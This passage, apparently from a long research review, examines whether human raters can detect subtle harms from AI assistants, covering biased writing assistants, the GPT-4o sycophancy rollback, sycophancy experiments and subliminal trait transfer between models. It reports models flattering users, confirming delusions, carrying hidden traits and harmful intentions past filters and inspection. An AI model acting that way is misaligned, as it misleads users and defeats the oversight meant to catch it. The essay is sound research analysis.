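The experiments measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the change in attitude lasts for weeks or months, or whether repeated use adds to it. If the change grew with each essay, it would be a gradual harm. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on both studies, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. The change in attitude could have that effect only if it lasted until people voted and was large enough to change their choice.

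A follow-up survey could settle this, but it would have to be large. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 1.3 points and a fifth of the half-point shift remains after a month. A survey comparing people who had used the assistant with people who had not would need about 2,650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining 0.1 points. That is more than took part in both experiments together, although recording everyone's opinion beforehand would reduce the number needed.

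### What a warning can correct

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' attitudes. Both messages resembled the brief notices in real products, such as ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*.

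Such a warning addresses only the first failure. Suppose a writer now rates standardised testing at 3.5 out of 5, and then learns that the assistant favoured it. To undo the influence, she would have to know that she would otherwise have said 3. She can't learn that from the warning, and her memory of her earlier opinion may have changed too.

Warnings have worked better in other settings. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 people in the United States discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of it. Without a warning, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read that the model was biased against their own political party. These people also argued back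 more. A general notice about bias that mentioned no party reduced persuasion significantly less. However, the AI was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning made people more resistant to correct claims. The result does not suggest that it helped them tell good arguments from bad ones.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Participants who had read a warning were less likely to follow its wrong advice and to repeat its errors later, when they worked alone. Even so, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who never had it. The right answer depended on whether dark or light cells were more common, so a suspicious participant could check by looking again. A writer who suspects an argument about the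 death penalty is misleading cannot check it so directly. This may be why the warnings to writers failed, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Writers who feel in control

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) propose a three-step process by which suggestions steer people who believe they are deciding for themselves. They derived it from interviews with 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, and they showed each person a replay of the session.

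1. **Attention capture.** The writer pauses to think, and within about two seconds a suggestion appears. The writer reads it instead of finishing the thought.
2. **Agreement-governed inclusion.** The writer asks "Do I agree with this?" rather than "What do I think?", and tends to keep whatever seems acceptable.
3. **Post-hoc personalisation.** The writer rephrases the suggestion or adds a personal example, which makes the idea feel like the writer's own.

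A rejected suggestion can also set the topic a person writes about. One participant disliked the assistant's praise of social media and wrote counterarguments to it. Others felt safe because they could edit anything. One admitted moving away from a neutral position but was comfortable with this because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back".

On this account, people miss the bias because they judge suggestions one at a time. Another participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". Each suggestion was defensible, like each rejection in the screening example. The bias lay in which true points the assistant raised, and a writer could see it only by considering all the suggestions together and asking what was missing.

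Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions and found that people wrote more about the topics their assistant favoured. Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which fits the idea that they spent much of the time evaluating suggestions. These sessions came from the 2023 study, so they are not independent evidence that assistants influence writers. The analysis also did not test whether the change in topics caused the change in attitudes. Naaman says he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. Researchers could test whether interrupted thinking causes the shift by randomly assigning some people to do the same. If it does, the shift should be smaller in that group.

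Writers also tend to leave text that AI has written on their behalf unchanged. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom to rate political proposals from 0 to 100, list their reasons and write a paragraph giving their opinion. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

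Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. Nobody had told the models to slant the text. Most writers said they would not want an AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that, on average, did so.

Writers may have noticed these changes and chosen not to edit them. Some may have accepted them in exchange for clearer prose, and paid participants have a reason to finish quickly. To test whether writers didn't know about the problem, Röttger and colleagues gave some of another 669 writers notices such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The notices had no reliable effect on editing or on which paragraph people preferred, so the researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation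 for the low rate of editing.

That conclusion applies to ignorance of the general tendency. A writer can know that AI often exaggerates and still be unable to tell whether it has done so in a particular paragraph. Ratings of how confident the paragraphs seemed varied so much that a random AI-assisted paragraph would seem more confident than a random unassisted one only about 60% of the time. The researchers needed thousands of readers to measure the distortion, while each writer had only their own impression of how a stranger would read the text.

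### When people disagree with a stereotype

A study of Spanish speakers seems more encouraging. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with statements about men and women. Twenty were stereotypes taken from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings". Another twenty were well-established facts written by people, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. Participants who did not know where the statements came from gave the stereotypes a median rating of 3 and the facts a median rating of 4.

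Telling participants that an AI had generated some of the statements changed little. The median for the stereotypes stayed at 3, and participants spent no longer on them, though they spent about 0.3 seconds longer on the facts. The researchers suggest that people may scrutinise AI content less than human writing, but finding that the label made little difference is not evidence of that.

The design can't show whether people detect bias, because the two sets of statements differed in more than bias. One set contained facts and the other sweeping generalisations, so participants could have preferred the facts simply because they were true. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that length and word choice may also have contributed. Participants never said whether they thought a statement was biased, and a neutral rating of 3 might mean suspicion, indifference or uncertainty.

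A better test would use pairs of statements that are equally plausible and similarly worded but differ in bias, and ask people to identify the biased ones. Comparing how often they flagged the biased statements with how often they flagged the fair ones would give d', a measure of how well they can tell the two apart. Even a high score would apply only to stereotypes that people see written out and stop to judge, whereas a writing assistant can shift opinions with a series of suggestions that contain no objectionable statement.

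### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one language model, the teacher, passes a trait to another, the student, through data that appear unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A reader with all of a writing assistant's suggestions could find even a very subtle bias in the wording, but these data seem to contain no relevant words. Subliminal learning acts on models rather than people, unlike the subliminal techniques that some laws ban, and the finding doesn't show that people could absorb an opinion from a list of numbers. It matters for human evaluators because developers often train models on other models' output, and someone may have to decide whether that output is safe to use.

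*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train the student on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats far more often than it did before this training.

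Inspecting the numbers one list at a time reveals very little. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists by a teacher model that favoured pandas from control lists. Given one list of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This corresponds to a d' of about 0.11. If that slight advantage is real and the lists are independent, combining the evidence from 1,000 lists would give a d' of about 3.4. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, which an evaluator who didn't know which trait to look for would not have.

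Other work confirms that the data can contain a signal that ordinary inspection misses. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. These scrambled lists passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect in small models called Pythia, and 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. Much of the signal can therefore lie in the frequencies, which nobody could judge from a single list.

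Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, detected such signals by measuring the probability that a model with only pre-training assigns to a text when it follows a suitable heading. This method distinguished numbers generated by an owl-loving model from those generated by a train-loving one. It also worked on answers from a model with a secret desire to harm the user, even after a filter had removed anything noticeably wrong. Language models asked to judge the same material did far worse, including the model that had produced it.

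Some supposedly unrelated data do contain visible clues. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a teacher model that preferred lions produced lists of names, and Lionel and Leo made up nearly 14% of them. A second filter, which used a simple instruction to remove references to the trait, eliminated both names.

The effect also depends on how the two models are related. Cloud and colleagues argued that if teacher and student start with the same internal settings, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also pushes it towards the teacher's other traits. Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting point greatly strengthens the effect but is not essential. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the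 two models had different starting points and had seen their pre-training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. Nief and colleagues trained their student models with LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of adjustable numbers. The effect was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. Tang and colleagues found the effect after retraining a whole model, though a much smaller one, so it can't be solely a product of LoRA.

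Testing the student's behaviour can reveal a trait that is hidden in the training data, but only if the test resembles the training. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when it was given the same standing instruction as in training. Without that instruction it mentioned them in 13%, compared with 9% before any training, so an evaluator who left the instruction out would have seen almost normal behaviour.

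## When users and testers approve of what may harm them

People can say whether they liked a reply even if they didn't notice that it influenced them, and developers collect huge numbers of these ratings. The ratings cost almost nothing to collect, arrive within seconds and come from the people the product is for. They are also good evidence of many faults, since a user knows at once when a reply ignores the question.

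### What approval can measure

Users' approval of an AI system reflects a harm only if they feel or foresee the effect, care about it, and report it while ratings are still being collected. Restaurant ratings have the same limits. A diner who rates a restaurant on the way out can report that the soup was cold, but the rating won't reflect food poisoning, which the diner can't foresee and which starts hours later. It also may not reflect kitchen noise that bothers only the neighbours.

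If any of these conditions fails, collecting more ratings doesn't help. Suppose users approve of 72% of replies from a flattering assistant and 70% from a candid one, and the flattering one leaves 3 users in 100 worse off a month later. Ten thousand ratings of each would probably show that users prefer the flattering assistant, but they wouldn't show the harm, because users gave every rating before it happened.

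Who gives the rating also matters. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and judges the reply. A stranger rating advice about someone else's quarrel has no stake in who was right, but also knows less about what happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial individually. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged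 them to act on impulse.

Three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour were available before the launch.

| Check | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | No launch test measured it |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | Only if users disliked it |
| Expert testers' own conversations | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Yes, but some testers were more concerned about tone and style |

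OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

Complaints began at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

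The public objected to a model that users in the A/B test had liked, perhaps because people who complain online differ from the average user. Or praise may seem earned to the person who receives it, and look absurd only when thousands of people compare what they were told. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

### A failure to detect or a failure to act

OpenAI says its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the testers had identified the problem and the company failed to act. Even by OpenAI's account, some testers had noticed something, and the company gave it too little weight.

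The mistake depended on how the company interpreted its users' approval. Suppose 1 update in 10 has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%. If trial users would like 80% of sound updates but only 30% of faulty ones, their approval lowers that chance to about 14%, and launching may look reasonable. But if the fault is flattery, users might like 90% of faulty updates and still 80% of sound ones. Their approval then raises the chance slightly, to 33%, and gives no reason to overrule the testers.

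The decision is hard to fault without knowing how often OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI has not published. Lambert points out that models often feel odd and that researchers are trained to trust measurements over gut feelings. He regards the episode as an error in training and evaluation, and rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose.

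The version OpenAI restored is a better example of a failure to detect harm. It dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Sam Altman, the chief executive, later described "the last couple of" updates, which included this one, as too sycophantic. One of the first signs of trouble was a wave of enthusiastic emails that Altman and other leaders received in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or which version was responsible.

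Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned an opt-in early trial for users, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. In signal detection terms, the new tests raise sensitivity, but only to sycophancy. The commitment to act on qualitative evidence lowers the criterion for blocking a launch, so OpenAI will sometimes delay a harmless update.

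OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with harms that users come to feel later, but not with harms they never notice or harms that fall on other people. Users may also dislike an improvement. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

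### Rating the advice and measuring its effect

The episode shows that people can approve of flattery, but it does not show that flattery leaves them worse off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both people's approval of flattery and its effects on them, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

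In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of messages. Half talked to a sycophantic AI, which endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and half to an AI that disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI were about 1.0 point more convinced that they had been in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 0.5 points higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it 0.6 points higher.

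The other two experiments used invented conflicts in which an online community had judged the participant's character to be in the wrong, and they found larger effects on people's judgement. In one, some participants were told that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Participants often described sycophantic advice as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many of them did not recognise the sycophancy.

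Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that took the other side. They left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as agreement, and they had no group that went without AI. The experiments therefore can't show whether sycophantic advice left people worse off than no advice. No one established who had been right in the 800 real conflicts either, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Still, an adviser who takes nearly everyone's side can't help people find out whether they should apologise.

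Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI over three weeks, or to use no AI. After each session, people with the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them.

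The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,510 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest or share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to build their confidence in that leaning.

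The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Extra sycophancy weakened the benefit but did not push people significantly further apart than having no AI. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, so in this case they preferred the version that benefited them more.

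| Experiment | Comparison | Users' ratings favoured | Effect of the more sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing or disapproving AI | The endorsing one | More certain of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral AI | The sycophantic one | Slightly less satisfied with real social life |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Very sycophantic or ordinary AI | The ordinary one | Less of the benefit that the ordinary AI brought |

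These results may differ because people like agreement up to a point, and ordinary chatbots are already close to that point. Conlon and Schwardmann favour this explanation. Another possible reason is that a decision about a few dollars doesn't threaten people's self-image the way a quarrel does. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by testing several levels of sycophancy on both kinds of problem.

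Users can also blame the wrong thing for bad advice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and mostly didn't notice how sycophancy affected the replies. One participant thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked it open-ended questions. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable because it had contradicted the participant's mistaken theory.

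### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments with volunteers can't show how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's AI chat service. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom show any of these directly, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each.

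- **Reality distortion potential** means that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.
- **Value judgement distortion potential** means that the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion potential** means that the user hands over decisions or actions that express personal values, such as what to write to an estranged relative.

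Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily. According to Anthropic's own summary, severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software.

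Language models, not researchers, read these conversations. One model screened out those with little relevance, and a second, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. To check the grades, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, the three above and four for risk factors such as emotional attachment to the AI. The model's grade matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second standard is lenient, because a model that always answered "mild" would meet it on every conversation except the severe ones.

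The check is also too small to confirm such a low rate. The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. A model that wrongly graded just 1% of the screened conversations as severe would produce about 1,100 severe grades even if there were no real cases, and even a perfect score on 50 conversations couldn't rule out a 1% error rate. The method may also miss real cases, since in a separate test the first screen discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full method would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

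### Potential harm and actual harm

A conversation with severe potential for disempowerment may not have harmed anyone. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The visit creates a potential for disempowerment, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor doesn't do what the patient would consider right.

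They therefore searched separately for signs that the potential had become actual, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, but no signs of actual value judgement distortion. The search for actual harm covered moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that ended in harm. Conversations with signs of actual reality distortion were about a tenth as common as those with moderate or severe potential for it.

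Sharma and colleagues think these counts are probably lower bounds, for three reasons. They could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, and someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. They could not link a conversation to the same person's later ones. And people can act on a distorted belief without ever realising that it is distorted. Most users who showed signs of actual reality distortion kept their distorted beliefs and expressed no regret.

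These reasons show that the method misses real cases, but its count is a lower bound only if it also includes few false positives. The researchers tuned this part of their method on a handful of known examples. They argue that if it were prone to false positives, it would have produced many obvious ones when they ran it on a larger set of conversations. That is some reassurance, but some false positives may not be obvious. For example, a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have learned something true.

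### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can click thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If users had noticed the potential for harm and disliked it, the share should have been lower.

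By contrast, conversations scored well below average when there were signs that action or value judgement distortion had actually occurred. Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see these exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. But part of the gap comes from the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign of actual harm, and so partly selected conversations in which the user was already unhappy. The result for value judgements is especially weak, because the researchers had found no confirmed example on which to test that part of their method.

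Actual reality distortion was the exception, because users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more thumbs-up than average. The researchers' method made low ratings more likely when users regretted what they had done, but these users mostly had no regrets. A developer who relied on ratings would count many of these conversations as successes.

The ratings have other limits. Only some users rate their conversations, and they probably do so more often when a conversation is very good or very bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The pattern did hold within each subject area, so it isn't just that people who discuss relationships click thumbs-up more.

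Training does not necessarily pass this preference on to a model. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people would judge helpful, honest and harmless, which is a broader training signal than raw clicks. They had it choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented requests. Its choices made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common.

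### When people want to defer

High ratings may also mean that users got what they wanted. Anthropic notes that these users actively asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and usually accepted the answer, rather than being passively manipulated. Sharma and colleagues concede that the ratings could reflect a "robust human desire to defer", and that deferring is not harmful in itself. Adults hand decisions to doctors, accountants and religious leaders, and few would call them disempowered. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes posts by users who knew that ChatGPT was sycophantic and still valued it as emotional support or a place to explore ideas without judgement.

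On this view, an evaluator who calls such conversations harmful is being paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues try to avoid this with a definition that measures people against their own values, not the researchers'. But their method never observes those values. A woman who finds small decisions exhausting might ask Claude what to cook, what to wear and how to answer her sister, and be glad to have the energy for other things. The model that grades her transcript might rate it as having severe action distortion potential, and the transcript would not show whether she agreed.

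The objection is much weaker for false beliefs. Someone who thinks his colleagues are spying on him wants to know whether they are, so telling him the truth doesn't override his wishes. He approves of a reply that confirms his suspicion because he believes the reply, so his approval is no evidence that he would accept being deceived.

For decisions and value judgements, approval deserves more weight, especially if people know the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, then asked which they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This looks like a real preference for comfort, which an outsider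 has no obvious standing to call a mistake.

But these people chose after a few minutes with each AI, and nobody had told them that three weeks with the sycophantic one might leave them less satisfied with their friends. A fairer test would tell them this before they chose. Many might reasonably accept the effect, since the measured effect is small, but they can't consent on behalf of other people. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to write a letter to the other person in a conflict. After non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. In a real conflict, a missing apology also harms the other person, whose rating the developer never receives.

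## Changing what evaluators see

A rater who reads advice about a quarrel never hears from the other person in it. Raters also seldom see the user's earlier conversations or how other users fared, and nobody sees how the user's life would have gone without the assistant. These gaps suggest an argument that human evaluators cannot detect gradual, diffuse or imperceptible harms at all:

1. The harm lies in a relation between an output and something else, such as earlier outputs, other people's outcomes or what would have happened otherwise.
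2. Evaluators see outputs one at a time.
3. Nobody can tell apart two cases that look the same in everything they see.
4. So no evaluator can detect the harm, however skilled, and adding more evaluators will not help.

### A gap in the argument

Step 3 is hard to dispute, because the rater who couldn't see how often each student had asked for an outline couldn't tell the two cases apart. But step 4 doesn't follow from the first three steps. Whether someone has burgled a house depends on whether the owner agreed to the visit, yet a neighbour may recognise a burglary from a broken window. Similarly, a harm can consist in a relation and still leave signs in a single output. The argument must also assume that harmful and harmless cases contain the same outputs in the same proportions.

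Suppose instead that finished outlines make up 60% of the replies to students who lose skill and 50% of the replies to other students. A rater who flags every finished outline has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, for a d' of 0.25, so a single reply does little to help the rater tell the two groups apart. But someone who counted the finished outlines in 100 replies to each student would expect about 60 for students who lose skill and 50 for the others, with a standard deviation of about 5, for a d' of about 2.

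In conversations about mental health, single replies do seem to carry signs of this kind. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play users with psychiatric vulnerabilities in conversations with nine chatbots. A model then scored how concerning each reply was, given only the reply and the message before it. The average of these scores correlated at 0.87 with another model's score for the whole conversation. This is weaker evidence about the student, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures and their messages often hinted at the illness, whereas a polite request for an outline may not hint at a lost skill.

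Step 2 describes common practice, which people can change and sometimes choose deliberately. *SimBench* (2025) describes 990 conversations from one dataset that raters could read in full, but the question they answered was only about the chatbot's last reply. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) withheld the conversation history from its automated classifier so that earlier replies would not influence its judgement of the current one. That helps to show which reply is at fault, but it also prevents the classifier from detecting repetition.

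Evaluators can also detect some harms by predicting them. Three psychiatrists wrote the simulated users' profiles for Weilnhammer and colleagues, drawing on what clinicians know about how mental illnesses persist. Reassurance, for example, briefly relieves a person with obsessive–compulsive disorder but can maintain the symptoms over time. A clinician who knows this can object to a reassuring reply without following the patient for a year. She can't tell which patients the reply will harm, but she can still judge how a chatbot should answer people with the disorder.

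Such knowledge has to come from someone who did follow patients, and experts without it can predict badly. Most of the researchers who forecast the result of Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophancy experiment got the direction wrong. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that evaluators cannot detect a harm if the outputs they see contain no sign of it and nobody has yet established what such outputs do to people. The remedy in that situation is to show evaluators something other than those outputs.

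### How much context changes a verdict

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how information about the user affects safety scores. They collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on problems such as debt, illness and isolation. A judge scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile.

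For highly vulnerable people, the scores for identical answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6, so the judge did not mark down every answer that came with a profile. But the judge was a language model, and the researchers did not formally validate its scores against human ratings or follow real people who took the advice. A profile full of debts and illnesses may also have made the model more likely to rate any answer unsafe (a lower criterion) without making it better at telling unsafe answers from safe ones.

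Context changes people's verdicts too. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes CASE-Bench, which pairs each of 450 requests, spread across 45 categories, with one safe and one unsafe context. Twenty-one people judged every combination. *Useless but Safe?* dropped three categories, including the promotion of social stereotypes, because context did not significantly change people's judgements. It dropped a fourth, crimes involving children, because people judged every request unsafe.

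There are several ways to give evaluators more to go on, and they reveal different things.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations and histories | Repetition and escalation | Reading time and users' privacy | How the user would have fared otherwise |
| Repeated tests of the same users | Changes in skill, belief or mood | Months of waiting, and dropout | Whether the assistant caused the change |
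| Group figures | Skews and small average differences | Thousands of well-labelled records | Causes, and groups that nobody recorded |
| Randomised withdrawal or exposure | The average effect of using the assistant | Large samples and ethical limits | Which people it harmed |
| Simulated users | How an assistant behaves under pressure | Careful checking of the simulation and the judge | Any effect on a real person |
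| Audits by users in their own setting | Harms that depend on a user's circumstances | Users' time and privacy | Harms that users don't notice |

### Longer records and repeated tests

Reading a whole conversation can reveal a failure that isn't visible in the final reply. In one test by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure but stagnant job against an offer in another place. The model began by asking questions and suggesting a way to compare the options. When the user grew impatient, it answered, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it admitted it had been too certain and went back to discussing trade-offs, so a rater who read only the last reply would have found nothing wrong.

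Evaluators may find it easier to recognise that a conversation has gone wrong than to say when. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), an automated safety system and human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on the turn where it first appeared. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing two chatbots, but less useful to an overseer who has to step in at the right moment.

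Reading a year of conversations takes a long time. Splitting the student's 2,000 replies among 20 raters would be faster, but each rater would see only 100 and might miss the change between September and June. Reading a summary would be faster still, but its author, human or machine, has to decide in advance what matters. Users may also object to a stranger reading their history, and Sharma and colleagues could not link one person's conversations even inside the company that held them.

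A transcript doesn't reliably reveal who the user is, either. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question. Some versions used the facts users said they would most likely mention, and others used the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap between the judge's scores with and without a profile.

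Evaluators can learn more by testing the user directly and repeating the test later. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on interaction harms, distinguish three things to measure: psychological effects such as changes in belief or mood, behavioural effects, and the quality of what the person and the AI produce together. For the student, these might be her confidence as a writer, how often she starts an essay alone, and the essays themselves. Her essays could improve even as she lost confidence and started fewer of them alone.

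Ibrahim and colleagues recommend first setting out how a property of the model is supposed to affect people. For example, training might reward complete answers, which leads the assistant to supply outlines. A student who receives them might then practise planning less and so plan badly in an exam. Researchers can test each link in this chain. If students who receive outlines practise planning just as much in other work, the link between outlines and practice fails, and any drop in exam results must have another cause.

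Repeated testing has problems. People often do better the second time they take a similar test, which can mask a decline. A student who knows she must write an essay alone every month may practise for it, and that practice may prevent the harm the test was meant to measure. Without a comparison group, evaluators cannot tell whether the assistant or a difficult year caused a decline.

### Comparisons between people

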